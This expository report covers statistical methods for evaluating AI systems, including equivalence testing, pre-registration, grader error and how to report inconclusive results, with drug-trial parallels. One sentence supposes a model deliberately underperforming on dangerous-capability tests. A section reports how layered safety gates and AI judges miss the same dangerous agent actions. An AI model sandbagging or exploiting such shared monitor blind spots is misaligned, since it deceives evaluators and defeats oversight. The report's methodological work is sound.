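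The firm can test its claims in a fixed order, each at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. This needs no correction, because the firm can announce a false claim only if the first false claim in the order passes. Suppose the firm had ranked its four languages by number of customers, as Python, SQL, Java and shell scripts. Python passes with a p-value of 0.030, SQL fails with 0.20, and the firm has to ignore Java's 0.004. Drug trials do something similar when they test secondary measures only after the primary one succeeds. The FDA cautions that a trial may never reach the claims at the end of a long list.

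The statistician Brian Wiens proposed a fallback method in 2003 that continues testing after a claim fails. The firm divides the 5% among its claims in advance and tests them in order. If a claim passes, the firm adds that claim's share to the next claim's, but if it fails, the firm can't reuse that share. With 1.25% each, Python and SQL fail, but Java passes at its 1.25% threshold. Shell scripts then get a threshold of 2.5% and also pass.

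| Procedure | Languages in which the firm may claim an improvement |
|---|---|
| No correction | Python, Java, shell scripts |
| Bonferroni | Java |
| Holm | Java, shell scripts |
| Fixed order | Python |
| Wiens's method, equal shares | Java, shell scripts |

If the firm had given Python 4% and divided the remaining 1% equally, Wiens's method would have supported only the Python claim. Each corrected procedure is legitimate, so a firm that chose among them after seeing the results could pick one that supported the language it most wanted to advertise. The registration therefore has to fix the procedure, the order and the shares.

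The firm doesn't have to divide the error rate among nested claims, where each claim implies the next. It could register tolerances of 1, 2 and 3 points and announce the smallest one that passes. If accuracy really fell by 2.5 points, "less than 1 point" and "less than 2 points" are both false. Any interval that fits within 1 point also fits within 2, so the firm can make a false claim only if the 2-point test wrongly passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Each tolerance still needs its own justification, since a low error rate doesn't make a 3-point loss negligible.

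### From "no worse" to "better" and back

Drug companies often want to claim that a new drug is better than an old one, or at least no worse. The European drug regulator EMEA covered switching between these claims in *Points to Consider on Switching Between Superiority and Non-Inferiority* (2000). As Yee quotes it in *From Non-Inferiority to Superiority*, a company that has shown its drug is no worse can then test whether it is better without correcting for multiple tests, because the tests form "a simple closed test procedure". The claims are nested, since a drug that is better is also no worse.

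Falling back from "better" to "no worse" doesn't raise the chance of a false claim either, provided that the company registered the margin, which is the largest shortfall that still counts as "no worse". A trial planned only to show superiority doesn't need a margin, so after a disappointing result the company could choose one that the confidence interval already satisfies. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft meant to replace the 2000 paper, bases the test on a margin specified in advance.

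The wording of a claim needs as much care as the test behind it. A sample protocol in slides from EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, sets a tolerance of 15 percentage points. If the interval for the difference in success rates lies above −15, the protocol calls the new drug "at least as effective" as the old one. This overstates the result, because the new drug could be almost 15 points worse. If the interval also lies above zero, the protocol tests for superiority and requires a p-value below 0.01. Yee points out that the two tests need not use the same error rate.

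### A ladder of claims for the update

The firm can combine these ideas in a ranked list of claims, with the exact sentence it may publish for each result. Its main claim is that the update changed accuracy by less than 2 points. The weakest fallback uses a limit of 3 points, because a larger loss would cost more than the update saves in computing. The firm uses 90% intervals from 1,000 items.

| Condition | Example | Permitted sentence |
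|---|---|---|
| Interval within −2 to +2 | −1.4 to +1.8 | "The update changed accuracy by less than 2 points." |
| Interval above 0 | +1.4 to +4.6 | "The update improved accuracy." |
| Interval above −2 | −0.6 to +2.6 | "The new version is no more than 2 points less accurate than the old one." |
| Interval above −3 | −2.6 to +0.6 | "The new version is no more than 3 points less accurate than the old one." |
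| Interval below −2 | −5.6 to −2.4 | "The update lowered accuracy by more than 2 points." |
| Any other interval | −4.1 to −0.9 | "The test did not show whether accuracy fell by 3 points or more." |

Each sentence begins "On Python requests from our customers" and is followed by the estimate and interval. The firm may use every sentence whose condition the interval meets. If the whole interval lies below zero, the firm must add that accuracy fell, even if the loss is within the tolerance. If the test did not support the main claim, the firm must say that too, or readers will mistake a fallback claim for the original goal.

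The first four sentences together carry at most a 5% risk of a false statement. "Changed by less than 2 points" and "improved" each imply the two weaker sentences below them. Neither of these stronger sentences implies the other, but both can be false only if accuracy fell by 2 points or more. In that case, either one could pass only if the interval wrongly lay above −2.

The ladder covers only one estimand, so a claim such as "The update improved accuracy on short requests" would need its own entry in the registration and its own share of the error rate.

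### SPECFORM

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, froze the permitted sentences before collecting any data. The study, SPECFORM, had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, turn short accounts of psychological theories into programs. Some accounts were in connected prose, while others had the same content under labels for what to hold fixed, what to change and how the output should respond. Panossian predicted that the labels would make the two models' programs behave more alike.

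The study made 320 requests in 16 randomised blocks and ran the resulting programs on numerical tests. One hypothesis concerned changes to a single input, and the other, changes to two inputs at once. Panossian analysed each hypothesis on the original scale and again after converting the values to ranks, applying 27 criteria each time, for a total of 108 evaluations. All of them had to pass, but only 19 did.

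One criterion required the labels to reduce the distance between the two models' programs by at least 0.15, on a scale with a maximum of 2. Another required a score of at least 0.80 for how well one model's program for a theory could be matched to the other's. These scores were between 0.47 and 0.52, about what guessing would give.

A rule this strict is very unlikely to support a false claim, but it can easily reject a true one. If each of 108 independent criteria had a 99% chance of passing, all of them would pass only 34% of the time. That figure is only an illustration because SPECFORM's criteria overlap, but adding a criterion can never make support more likely.

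The registration allowed three outcomes. If every criterion passed, Panossian could publish a fixed statement of the finding. If the run was valid but any criterion failed, Panossian had to write that the hypothesis "was not supported under the frozen SPECFORM conditions" and name each failed criterion. If the run broke an integrity rule, Panossian had to call the study invalid and draw no confirmatory conclusion.

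These limits mattered for one result that looked impressive. When the tests changed two inputs at once, the labels reduced the distance by 0.517 on the original scale (p = 0.00125). This was the only one of 20 tests to pass a Bonferroni correction. On the rank scale, the reduction was 0.069, below the required 0.15. Panossian reports both figures, but under the registration no secondary result may serve as a "partial or consolation finding".

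The registration also required validity to be settled before support, so that nobody could decide after seeing the results whether a fault was serious. The two-input stage failed one of its 13 validity checks, the one requiring every sample to finish at the first attempt. A local check of stored files had timed out, and three runs were repeated. The software recorded the stage as invalid, but Panossian treats it as valid because the timeout happened before the program read any sample-specific data and later checks found no altered files.

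That is a sensible assessment of the data, but it is hard to reconcile with the registered rule. Panossian's table lists the failed check among the faults that make a run invalid, and the fixed order was meant to prevent people from judging a fault harmless after the results are in. Xu and Chen were stricter about their missing hashes and gave up all verdicts for the affected study. Panossian's leniency makes little difference here because the single-input stage had already failed. But if both stages had passed every criterion, it would have let an invalid run count as support. A better registration would have listed the technical faults that allow a repeat.

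### What a rule with only two verdicts loses

SPECFORM's verdict of "not supported" covers both defeated and inconclusive claims. For the single-input hypothesis, the estimated reduction in distance was 0.031 on the original scale (p = 0.40) and −0.038 on the rank scale (p = 0.85). These figures imply rough 90% intervals of −0.17 to +0.23 and −0.10 to +0.02, respectively. The required reduction of 0.15 falls within the first interval but above the second, so the original-scale criterion is inconclusive and the rank-scale criterion is defeated.

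An all-must-pass claim is defeated if any of its parts is defeated. On the rank scale, the estimate is about five standard errors below 0.15, far enough to survive a correction for all 108 criteria. By this rough calculation, the data defeat the joint claim, which is a stronger conclusion than Panossian was allowed to publish. Some parts of the claim remain open, and a later study could test those on their own. With a three-way rule, Panossian could have reported both the defeat of the joint claim and the parts still open.

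The loss is worse when a test had little chance of success. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether language models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors. One of several registered hypotheses was that this difference grows with the amount of safety training. With only five models, a rank correlation has to reach 0.9 to be significant in a one-sided test at 5%, so the models would have to fall in almost exactly the predicted order. The observed correlation was 0.10. Gringras reports no support for the hypothesis but also describes the test as underpowered, which a bare verdict of "not supported" would have left out.

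## Whether the evaluation could have detected a difference

An equivalence test can pass with a well-justified tolerance and plenty of data even though the two systems differ by more than the tolerance. This happens if the evaluation makes different systems look alike, for example because the grader makes many mistakes or most of the tasks are too easy. The confidence interval does not reflect this problem, because it covers only sampling uncertainty.

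### Assay sensitivity

Assay sensitivity is a drug trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The definition comes from an international guideline, published in the United States as FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). EMA's 2025 draft guideline still refers companies to it. A trial without assay sensitivity will fail to show that an effective drug beats a placebo. But if the company claims only that its drug is no worse than an established one, a drug that does nothing may pass the same trial.

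Unlike a trial that finds a difference, a trial that finds equivalence doesn't itself show that it could have detected a difference, so the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere. The FDA asks whether similar trials in the past reliably distinguished effective treatments from ineffective ones, and whether the new trial was run in a way that preserved that ability. The standard drugs for depression and anxiety work, but many well-run trials can't distinguish them from a placebo. If two antidepressants perform equally in such a trial, perhaps neither had any effect in it.

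Running a trial carelessly can make equivalence easier to claim. If patients skip their pills, take other medicines or don't have the disease, the observed difference shrinks. Investigators who hope to show equivalence have less reason to prevent these problems than those who hope to show a difference. The guideline adds that some faults, such as imprecise measurement, also widen the interval, which makes equivalence harder to show.

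### Random scoring errors

Suppose the firm's update lowered accuracy from 80% to 77%, so the claim that it changed accuracy by less than 2 points is false. The grader gets 20% of outcomes wrong at random. It accepts only 80% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects only 80% of wrong ones (its specificity). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how such errors change the average score. Their formula is equivalent to:

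reported accuracy = sensitivity × true accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy)

The old version scores 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68.0%, and the new one scores 66.2%, so the 3-point loss appears as 1.8 points, which is within the tolerance. This grader multiplies any true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, or 0.6.

If the errors are independent for the two versions, they also raise the share of items on which the versions disagree from 10% to about 36%, which widens the interval. The table shows how often the equivalence test would wrongly pass.

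| Items | No scoring errors | 20% of outcomes flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | under 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 10% | 33% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 28% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 96% | 100% |

With 1,000 items, the errors make the interval too wide for the claim to pass. More data would narrow the interval, but around the wrong value. The test's 5% error rate applies to the difference in reported scores, not the difference in accuracy, so it doesn't protect against this problem.

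If the firm knows how common these errors are, it can correct for them by dividing the reported difference and its interval by 0.6. With a million items, a typical reported interval of −1.9 to −1.7 supports equivalence, but the corrected interval of −3.2 to −2.8 defeats it. If the update changed nothing, the firm would need about 21,200 items with the correction to have an 80% chance of supporting its claim, compared with 2,140 with perfect scoring. It also needs people to label a sample of answers to estimate the grader's error rates, and the final interval has to include the uncertainty in those estimates.

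### Graders that treat two models differently

A grader may also make more mistakes with one model's answers than with the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but two AI judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. A method that used separate labelled answers for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

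A judge's errors can cancel a difference as well as reverse it, so a judge that scored the firm's new version slightly too high could hide the whole 3-point loss. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and weakening the claim if those rates are high or differ between models.

Checking that a judge's quality doesn't differ between two models is an equivalence problem. On maths questions, the interval for the difference in one judge's quality between the two models ran from −0.25 to +0.02, which includes zero. Yet the shared correction produced an estimated gap of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero, when the models were really 0.3 points apart. Fiedler therefore treats an interval for the difference in judge quality that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for using a shared correction.

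When failures are rare, the main danger is that the judge misses them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge for transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns and reported no defects at all in one batch. The paper concludes that such a result can't bound the true rate without independent human data. Suppose the firm knew from such data that its grader caught one file deletion in five. A clean result on 299 tasks would then support only "fewer than 5%", and the firm would need 1,497 clean tasks to support "fewer than 1%".

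### Other ways to make different systems look alike

Tasks that every version solves, or that none can solve, can hide a loss even if the scoring is perfect. Suppose every version solves the same half of the test items, but customers seldom ask anything that easy. A 3-point loss on customers' requests then shrinks to 1.5 points in the test. The versions also disagree on half as many items, 5% instead of 10%, which narrows the interval. With 10,000 items, the equivalence test would wrongly pass about 72% of the time.

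*Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical parallel. Where malaria is common, adults often recover from it on their own, so an ineffective drug can produce excellent results in adults and then fail in children.

Poor prompting or missing tools can lower two models' scores to the same level. The FDA advises checking whether a drug that looks weak was given at too low a dose, and a short token limit has a similar effect on a model. If neither version of a model can run code during the test but both can when customers use them, the firm won't discover that an update made the model worse at debugging.

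Hiding which system produced which answer doesn't fully prevent biased grading. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* points out that an assessor who wants the new treatment to pass can report similar outcomes for everyone. A grader can also give similar scores to everything without any such motive. In Zhang and Yang's study, Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of research proposals the same score, so it would make almost any two sets of proposals look equal.

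People in a study may not keep to their assigned group's conditions. Suppose a developer claims that access to its model raises beginners' success at a laboratory task by less than 5 points, when the true effect is 8 points. If 20% of the group with access never use the model and 20% of the control group use it anyway, the expected difference between the groups shrinks to 4.8 points.

Mo, Lim and colleagues report that if 10% of the patients in a trial switch to the other treatment, the risk of wrongly declaring an inferior drug "no worse" can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. But if patients who can't tolerate the new drug take nothing instead, the drug looks worse and the "no worse" claim becomes harder to support.

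Leaving out people who did not get their assigned treatment can introduce a different bias. In one arthritis trial, 37% of the patients assigned to reduced doses stayed on full treatment because their disease was poorly controlled. Excluding them may have left mostly mild cases in the reduced-dose group, which would make lower doses look safer than they are.

A model that recognises a test of dangerous capabilities could underperform on purpose. If two models did this, they would look equally harmless even if their real abilities differed.

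### Checks that belong in the registration

Reviewers of registered reports ask for checks on whether a study can answer its question. PCI Registered Reports, which reviews study plans, calls these checks "outcome-neutral conditions", and its examples include positive controls and the absence of floor or ceiling effects. Springer's *Registered report guidelines* require researchers to describe any such conditions in full beforehand. The checks must be independent of the hypotheses, so that getting the hoped-for result doesn't count as passing one. According to TU Delft's *Registered Reports Guidelines*, reviewers judge after the study whether the data met the conditions.

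The firm could register these:

| Check | Example of a registered condition |
|---|---|
| Positive control | The 90% interval for a planted 3-point loss lies wholly below −2 |
| Scorer agreement | For each version, the grader agrees with experts on at least 95% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones |
| Floor and ceiling | The old version solves between 30% and 90% of the items |
| Tools | Each version completes ten trial tasks that require running code |

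The agreement check needs separate limits for correct and wrong answers. If 98% of the answers are correct, a grader that accepts every answer agrees with the experts 98% of the time but detects none of the wrong ones. A grader that only just meets both limits still shrinks the reported difference by a tenth, so the firm should compare that difference with 1.8 points instead of 2.

A positive control is a comparison known to contain a difference. The firm could take the old version's answers to 1,000 items, make 30 of the correct ones incorrect, and have the grader score the original and altered sets as if they came from two versions. With perfect scoring, the interval would run from −3.9 to −2.1, which meets the condition. If 20% of the grader's scores were random errors, the interval would meet the condition in only about 4% of runs.

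The planted difference has to be close to the tolerance. If the firm broke 300 answers, the same poor grader would measure a loss of about 18 points and pass easily, although it still couldn't reliably detect a loss of 3.

Drug safety trials follow this principle when they test whether a drug lengthens the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat's electrical cycle. Darpo (2010) explains in *The thorough QT/QTc study* that the trial must be large enough to exclude an effect above 10 milliseconds and must include both a placebo and a positive control. The positive control is usually the antibiotic moxifloxacin. According to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, it is used to check that the trial can detect a change at the threshold of regulatory concern, typically about 5 milliseconds.

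Planting faults in answers tests only the grader, and these faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. To check the tasks, prompts and tools as well, the firm could include an older model known from customer data to be about 3 points worse. The FDA recommends a similar design for drug trials, in which one group receives the new drug, another an established drug and a third a placebo. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial can't show whether the new one works.

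A failed check makes the run invalid, so the firm can't count the claim as supported. It is safer to withhold a verdict of "defeated" too, until the firm has fixed the fault and repeated the run. Random errors only shrink differences, so a loss that is still visible despite them is probably real, but the judges in Fiedler's study also reported differences that did not exist.

### Do safety gates fail independently?

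Companies often place several gates between an AI agent and the actions it proposes, so that one gate can stop a dangerous action that another misses. Yang (2026) tested whether gates miss the same dangerous actions in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. The gates were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges.

Of 560 actions that the gates should have blocked, the rules missed 13.4% and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their failures were independent, about 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% did. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independent failures would let 1.1% get past both, but 5.2% did.

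Failures were significantly associated in all six pairs of judges, but in none of the four pairs that matched the rules with a judge. To test whether the rules and the judges really failed independently, Yang registered an equivalence test based on the odds ratio, which is the odds that one gate misses an action the other missed, divided by the odds that it misses an action the other caught. A ratio of 1 means independence, and the registered bounds were 0.5 and 2.

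| Rules paired with | Odds ratio | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.19 | 0.31 to 10.02 |
| Claude Haiku | 1.19 | 0.56 to 2.32 |
| Claude Opus | 0.86 | 0.37 to 1.79 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.72 | 0.36 to 1.35 |

No interval lies entirely inside or entirely outside the bound, so the claim of independence is inconclusive for all four pairs. For every pair except the one with Sonnet, the interval would have been too wide to fit inside the bound even if the odds ratio had been exactly 1.

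Yang had also registered a looser bound, a correlation below 0.30, taken from the weakest correlation in an earlier study of layered defences. All four pairs passed. But the registration also required testing the pairs of judges against this bound, and disqualified the bound if a pair known to fail together passed. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet passed despite an odds ratio of about 8.5, so the bound was disqualified. The paper calls this comparison a negative control, but in this report's terms it is a positive control, because it contains a known dependence.

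The bound was too loose given the miss counts. GPT-5.5 missed 8 actions and Sonnet missed 95, including 5 of the 8 that GPT-5.5 missed. Even if Sonnet had missed all 8, the correlation would have been only 0.27, so this pair could not have reached 0.30. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the highest possible correlation was 0.31, so passing the looser bound is almost no evidence about whether they fail independently.

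The registration came after the main analysis. Yang had already calculated the four odds ratios from an earlier set of judge verdicts, and afterwards collected new verdicts from three of the judges. Registering this late would normally be a serious weakness, but the bounds came from sources outside the study, and Yang kept the main bound despite knowing that the odds ratio for GPT-5.5 fell outside it. Since neither bound supported independence, there is little reason to suspect that the choice of bounds was self-serving.

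The data also included a set of tasks that was too easy to distinguish one combination of rules and judge from another. It came from the benchmark on which the developers had tuned the rules, and the rules and a judge never failed together on its 129 dangerous actions. On another team's collection of risky scripts, every gate missed most cases, and the failures of the rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

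Yang concludes that the study detected no coupling between the rules and the judges but did not establish independence. A company can use their combined miss rate without assuming independence. The rules and Claude Opus together missed 7 of the 560 actions, with a 95% interval for the miss rate of about 0.5% to 2.6%. This result applies only to similar actions and to attackers who don't adapt to the gates.

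## Reporting and acting on an inconclusive result

An evaluator still has to write up an inconclusive result, and someone may have to make a decision before better data arrive. Both tasks are harder when the evaluation concerns a danger, because readers want to know whether the system is safe and can't tell from the data.

### A laboratory trial with nine successes

Language models now beat most experts on written tests of laboratory biology. For example, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post (2026). This raises the worry that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps novices in a real laboratory.

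The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other half could use the internet, but with language models blocked. Nobody taught either group any methods, and participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

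The registered hypothesis was that access to language models would raise the rate at which people completed the sequence. Of the 77 people with access, 4 (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval includes both large increases and large decreases, so the claim is inconclusive.

The researchers had expected many more successes. Their pilot work suggested rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and at those rates 75 people per group would have given 90% power. Experts and professional forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the comparison rests on nine successes. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. Even these figures look too high, since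 at the same base rate Fisher's exact test, which the trial used because the counts were small, would detect the two effects only about 23% and 57% of the time.

The abstract concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. It omits an important caveat from the discussion, that "low event rates in both arms limit informativeness", and doesn't specify how large an increase would count as substantial.

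The paper's discussion overstates one result in the models' favor by saying that they improved performance at growing cells. In the main analysis, 68.8% of people with models and 55.3% of those without succeeded at this task, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). The improvement was significant among people who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025), and people with models also succeeded about six days sooner (p = 0.02). But the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, so the finding is promising but not established.

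### What the trial excludes

The trial was designed to show a benefit, so its published methods set no tolerance below which a benefit would count as negligible. A safety team's claim that the models "less than double a novice's chance of completing the sequence" would be inconclusive, because the interval for the ratio extends past 2. A claim of "less than triple" would be supported, because the interval ends below 3. A 90% interval, which suits a one-sided claim at the 5% level, has an upper limit of about 2.2 and leads to the same verdicts. Both tolerances are illustrations chosen after the data were known, so neither verdict is a finding of the trial.

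The registered estimand was the difference between the two completion rates, not their ratio. The estimated difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a standard 95% interval from about −10 to +7. This interval excludes both the 21.6-point increase in the researchers' plan and the 15-point increase that the forecasters expected. Yet the corresponding ratios, 2.15 and 2.25, both lie inside the interval for the ratio. Both results can hold because so few people succeeded without models that doubling their completion rate would add less than 7 points.

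A safety team therefore has to decide whether it cares about the absolute or the relative increase in successes. If 1,000 similar people tried the same tasks for eight weeks, the models would probably add no more than about 70 successes. With more time or better equipment, more people would succeed without models, so doubling the success rate would add many more successes. The trial provides little evidence about whether such a doubling is possible.

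The result should still change a reader's mind a little. The data are about 2.5 times as probable if the models make no difference as they are if the models double the success rate. Someone who thought the two equally likely would lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to 29%. One of the trial's researchers reports in the METR post that several people revised their risk estimates "somewhat downwards" after seeing the result, which seems about right.

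### Keeping the pooled estimate separate

After the main result proved imprecise, Hong and colleagues combined all five of the study's tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that language models multiply success at a "typical" task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This pooled estimate predicts the ratio for a hypothetical new task, whereas the main result counts people who completed three particular tasks. The two are easy to confuse because their intervals have the same upper end.

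The model also uses data from each task to improve the estimates for the others. When the researchers applied it to the core sequence, the estimated ratio rose from 0.79 to 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). This approach is reasonable if the tasks are similar, and it makes good use of sparse data. However, the researchers chose the model after seeing the results, so a report should label the estimate exploratory and never substitute it for the registered one.

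The exploratory results suggest how to design a better trial. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, although this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the same people contributed to many of the steps. A future trial could register progress through the steps as its main outcome, which would give it useful data even if hardly anyone finished.

### A template for the report

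A report of an inconclusive result should let readers see what the test could have shown, what it did show and what is still possible. The template below has an entry for each part, filled in for the novice trial.

| Part | Novice trial |
|---|---|
| Registered claim and tolerance | Access to language models raises the share of novices who complete the core sequence; no tolerance given |
| Estimate and interval | 5.2% against 6.6%; ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
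| Verdict | Inconclusive |
| Effects excluded | A tripling of the completion rate; an increase of more than about 7 percentage points |
| Effects not excluded | A doubling of the completion rate; a fall by three-quarters |
| Deviations and changes | Before seeing which group was which, the researchers changed the statistical test and cut the amount of virus required to a fifth; two new models became available during the trial |
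| Data that would settle it | About 730 participants, to show that the models less than double the completion rate |

The last entry assumes that about 6.6% of both groups would succeed and that the researchers want 80% power. Under those assumptions, they would need nearly five times as many people as before. About 220 people would be enough if more time or easier tasks raised the success rate in each group to 18.8%, the rate originally expected without models. Without this entry, readers can't tell whether a slightly larger test would answer the question or whether it is practically unanswerable.

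The entry on deviations matters even when the changes look harmless. Hong and colleagues lowered the virus requirement because they could supply participants with only small volumes of DNA. They didn't know the results by group when they did this, so they couldn't have chosen the new limit to favour either group. The addition of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 near the end of the trial is a different kind of deviation, because it changed what "access to language models" meant for the last two of the eight weeks.

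### Three sentences to rewrite

People who summarise a result in a sentence usually leave out the entries on excluded and non-excluded effects. The table gives three common faulty sentences and possible replacements. The second concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads.

| Faulty sentence | Result behind it | Better sentence |
|---|---|---|
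| "Language models had no effect on novices." | Ratio 0.79, interval 0.24 to 2.62 | "The trial did not settle whether language models help novices finish. It excluded a tripling of their completion rate but not a doubling." |
| "The model is robust to prompt injection." | 1 success in 100 attacks; registered limit 3% | "One of 100 attacks from our test set succeeded. The true rate for such attacks could be as high as 4.7%, so we have not shown that it is below 3%." |
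| "The new version performs the same as the old one." | −1.0 points, 90% interval −2.6 to +0.6; tolerance 2 points | "The new version scored 1.0 point lower. We have not shown that the change is smaller than 2 points, but we can exclude a loss of 3 points or more." |

Each replacement is longer, and a press office will probably want to shorten it. If only one clause can stay, it should be the one that says what the test did not show. "We could not tell whether the new version is as accurate" is vague but true, and the data don't support "performs the same".

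"Robust to prompt injection" has a further fault, because it names no population of attacks.

### "Cannot be settled at this budget"

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Joyjeet Singh, 2026) has a good label for an inconclusive verdict. Singh rebuilt a program that learns to predict how a four-legged robot moves. Engineers can use its predictions to train the robot's controller in simulation. The original developers claimed that the program predicts further ahead if it trains on its own earlier predictions instead of the recorded positions.

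Singh's first registered rule compared the two methods eight steps ahead. He ran the comparison with two amounts of training and two lengths of test data, and the interval for the difference included zero in all four cases. The verdict was "CANNOT BE SETTLED AT THIS BUDGET", meaning that the limit was the resources rather than the methods.

After at least four times as much training, with three runs of each method, the claimed method had a small advantage eight steps ahead, and the interval excluded zero. Singh computed this result after the first verdict and rightly left that verdict in place. A program trained for longer is also a different system, so the new result supports a claim about longer training, and the original comparison remains unresolved.

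The first rule also specified the wrong distance. The developers had claimed an advantage far into the future, but Singh had tested only eight steps ahead. In a later registered test at 368 steps, the method they had claimed was better did outperform on all ten recordings. An evaluator with an inconclusive result should therefore check whether the registered comparison tested the developers' claim before collecting more data.

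Singh reports the smallest difference that some of his tests could reliably detect, which helps readers interpret the failures. He tested whether disagreement among several copies of the program predicts its errors better than a simpler signal does. Over 20 long stretches of data, the advantage was 0.14 on a correlation scale, but the test could reliably detect only 0.29 or more. He then registered a new test that divided the data into 70 shorter stretches and could reliably detect an advantage of 0.17. The advantage in that test was 0.28 (interval 0.20 to 0.39), although for predictions over a shorter period. Singh concludes by describing the remaining gaps as "limits on what could be resolved, not findings in either direction".

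### What existing guidance asks for

CONSORT, the standard checklist for reports of clinical trials, has an extension for equivalence and non-inferiority trials. Investigators who follow it state and justify the tolerance, base the sample size on it, and interpret the result against it. Hong and colleagues followed the main checklist, and the extension did not apply because theirs was a trial of benefit. But people who use a failed trial of benefit as evidence of safety are treating it as an equivalence trial, so they need the information that the extension covers.

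Guidance for AI evaluations has so far concentrated on design and disclosure. For example, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) suggests ways to make results valid and reproducible, from an evaluation's design to its documentation. It covers both benchmarks and human uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's performance. Its intended readers include developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, whom the EU's AI Act requires to run evaluations.

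Nine national governments and the European Union cooperate on evaluation methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Best Practice*, the network's 2026 guide to automated tests, calls pre-registration best practice, recommends a power analysis where possible, and asks for a measure of uncertainty with every result. But it explicitly excludes the interpretation of results, and refers readers to RAND for uplift studies.

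The guide suggests that pre-registration include the approval of draft reports before the evaluators start work on the model. This would help with inconclusive results, because a team that has to draft a report for each possible verdict will write the inconclusive version before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

The Canadian government post *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, two models answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly, and because their intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think one is better. This is a useful warning against over-reading small gaps, but overlap is a poor general test. Suppose two models answer 830 and 860 of the same 1,000 questions correctly, and exactly one of them is right on only 50 questions. Their separate 95% intervals, about 81% to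 85% and 84% to 88%, overlap. But the paired 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.6 to 4.4 percentage points, so the second model is clearly better on questions of this kind. Evaluators should report an interval for the difference itself.

Limited access to a model can create uncertainty that confidence intervals don't include. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models for biological risks, has committed to disclosing when a developer gives it too little access and explaining how this probably affected the risk judgment. It also indicates whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions, and publishes corrections. These commitments would help a reader tell whether a verdict is inconclusive because the test was small or because the evaluators couldn't examine the right version of the model.

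The network's guide, the Canadian post and SecureBio's principles all help readers judge the quality of an evaluation. None of them recommends that evaluators state a tolerance or say which results would leave a claim undecided, so an evaluator could follow all three and still present an inconclusive result as reassuring.

### The verdict and the decision

A verdict describes what the data show about a claim. A decision also depends on how much harm each mistake would do, whether it could be undone, and what is likely to change. The firm with the updated coding model tested it on 1,000 items, and the equivalence claim was inconclusive, with an interval from −2.6 to +0.6 points. On the firm's earlier figures, the update saves $60,000 a month and each point of lost accuracy costs $20,000. Even a loss of 2.6 points would cost $52,000 a month, less than the update saves. The firm should therefore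 probably release it, but can't tell customers that accuracy is unchanged.

Decisions about dangerous capabilities often involve a broader question than the one a trial tests. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running such studies. One complained that people confuse how well users perform with AI now and how well they would perform a few years after a model's release, once they had learned to use it. The novice trial directly measured only the first. For example, two-fifths of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and later users may make better use of this feature. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

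Inconclusive results are probably common in this field. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, fewer than the novice trial. That may be plenty if half the participants succeed at the task, but it is far too few if only one in twenty does. The interviewees expected that 3 of the 16 studies would never be published, for commercial or security reasons, so outsiders can't pool all the evidence.

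### Who has to prove what

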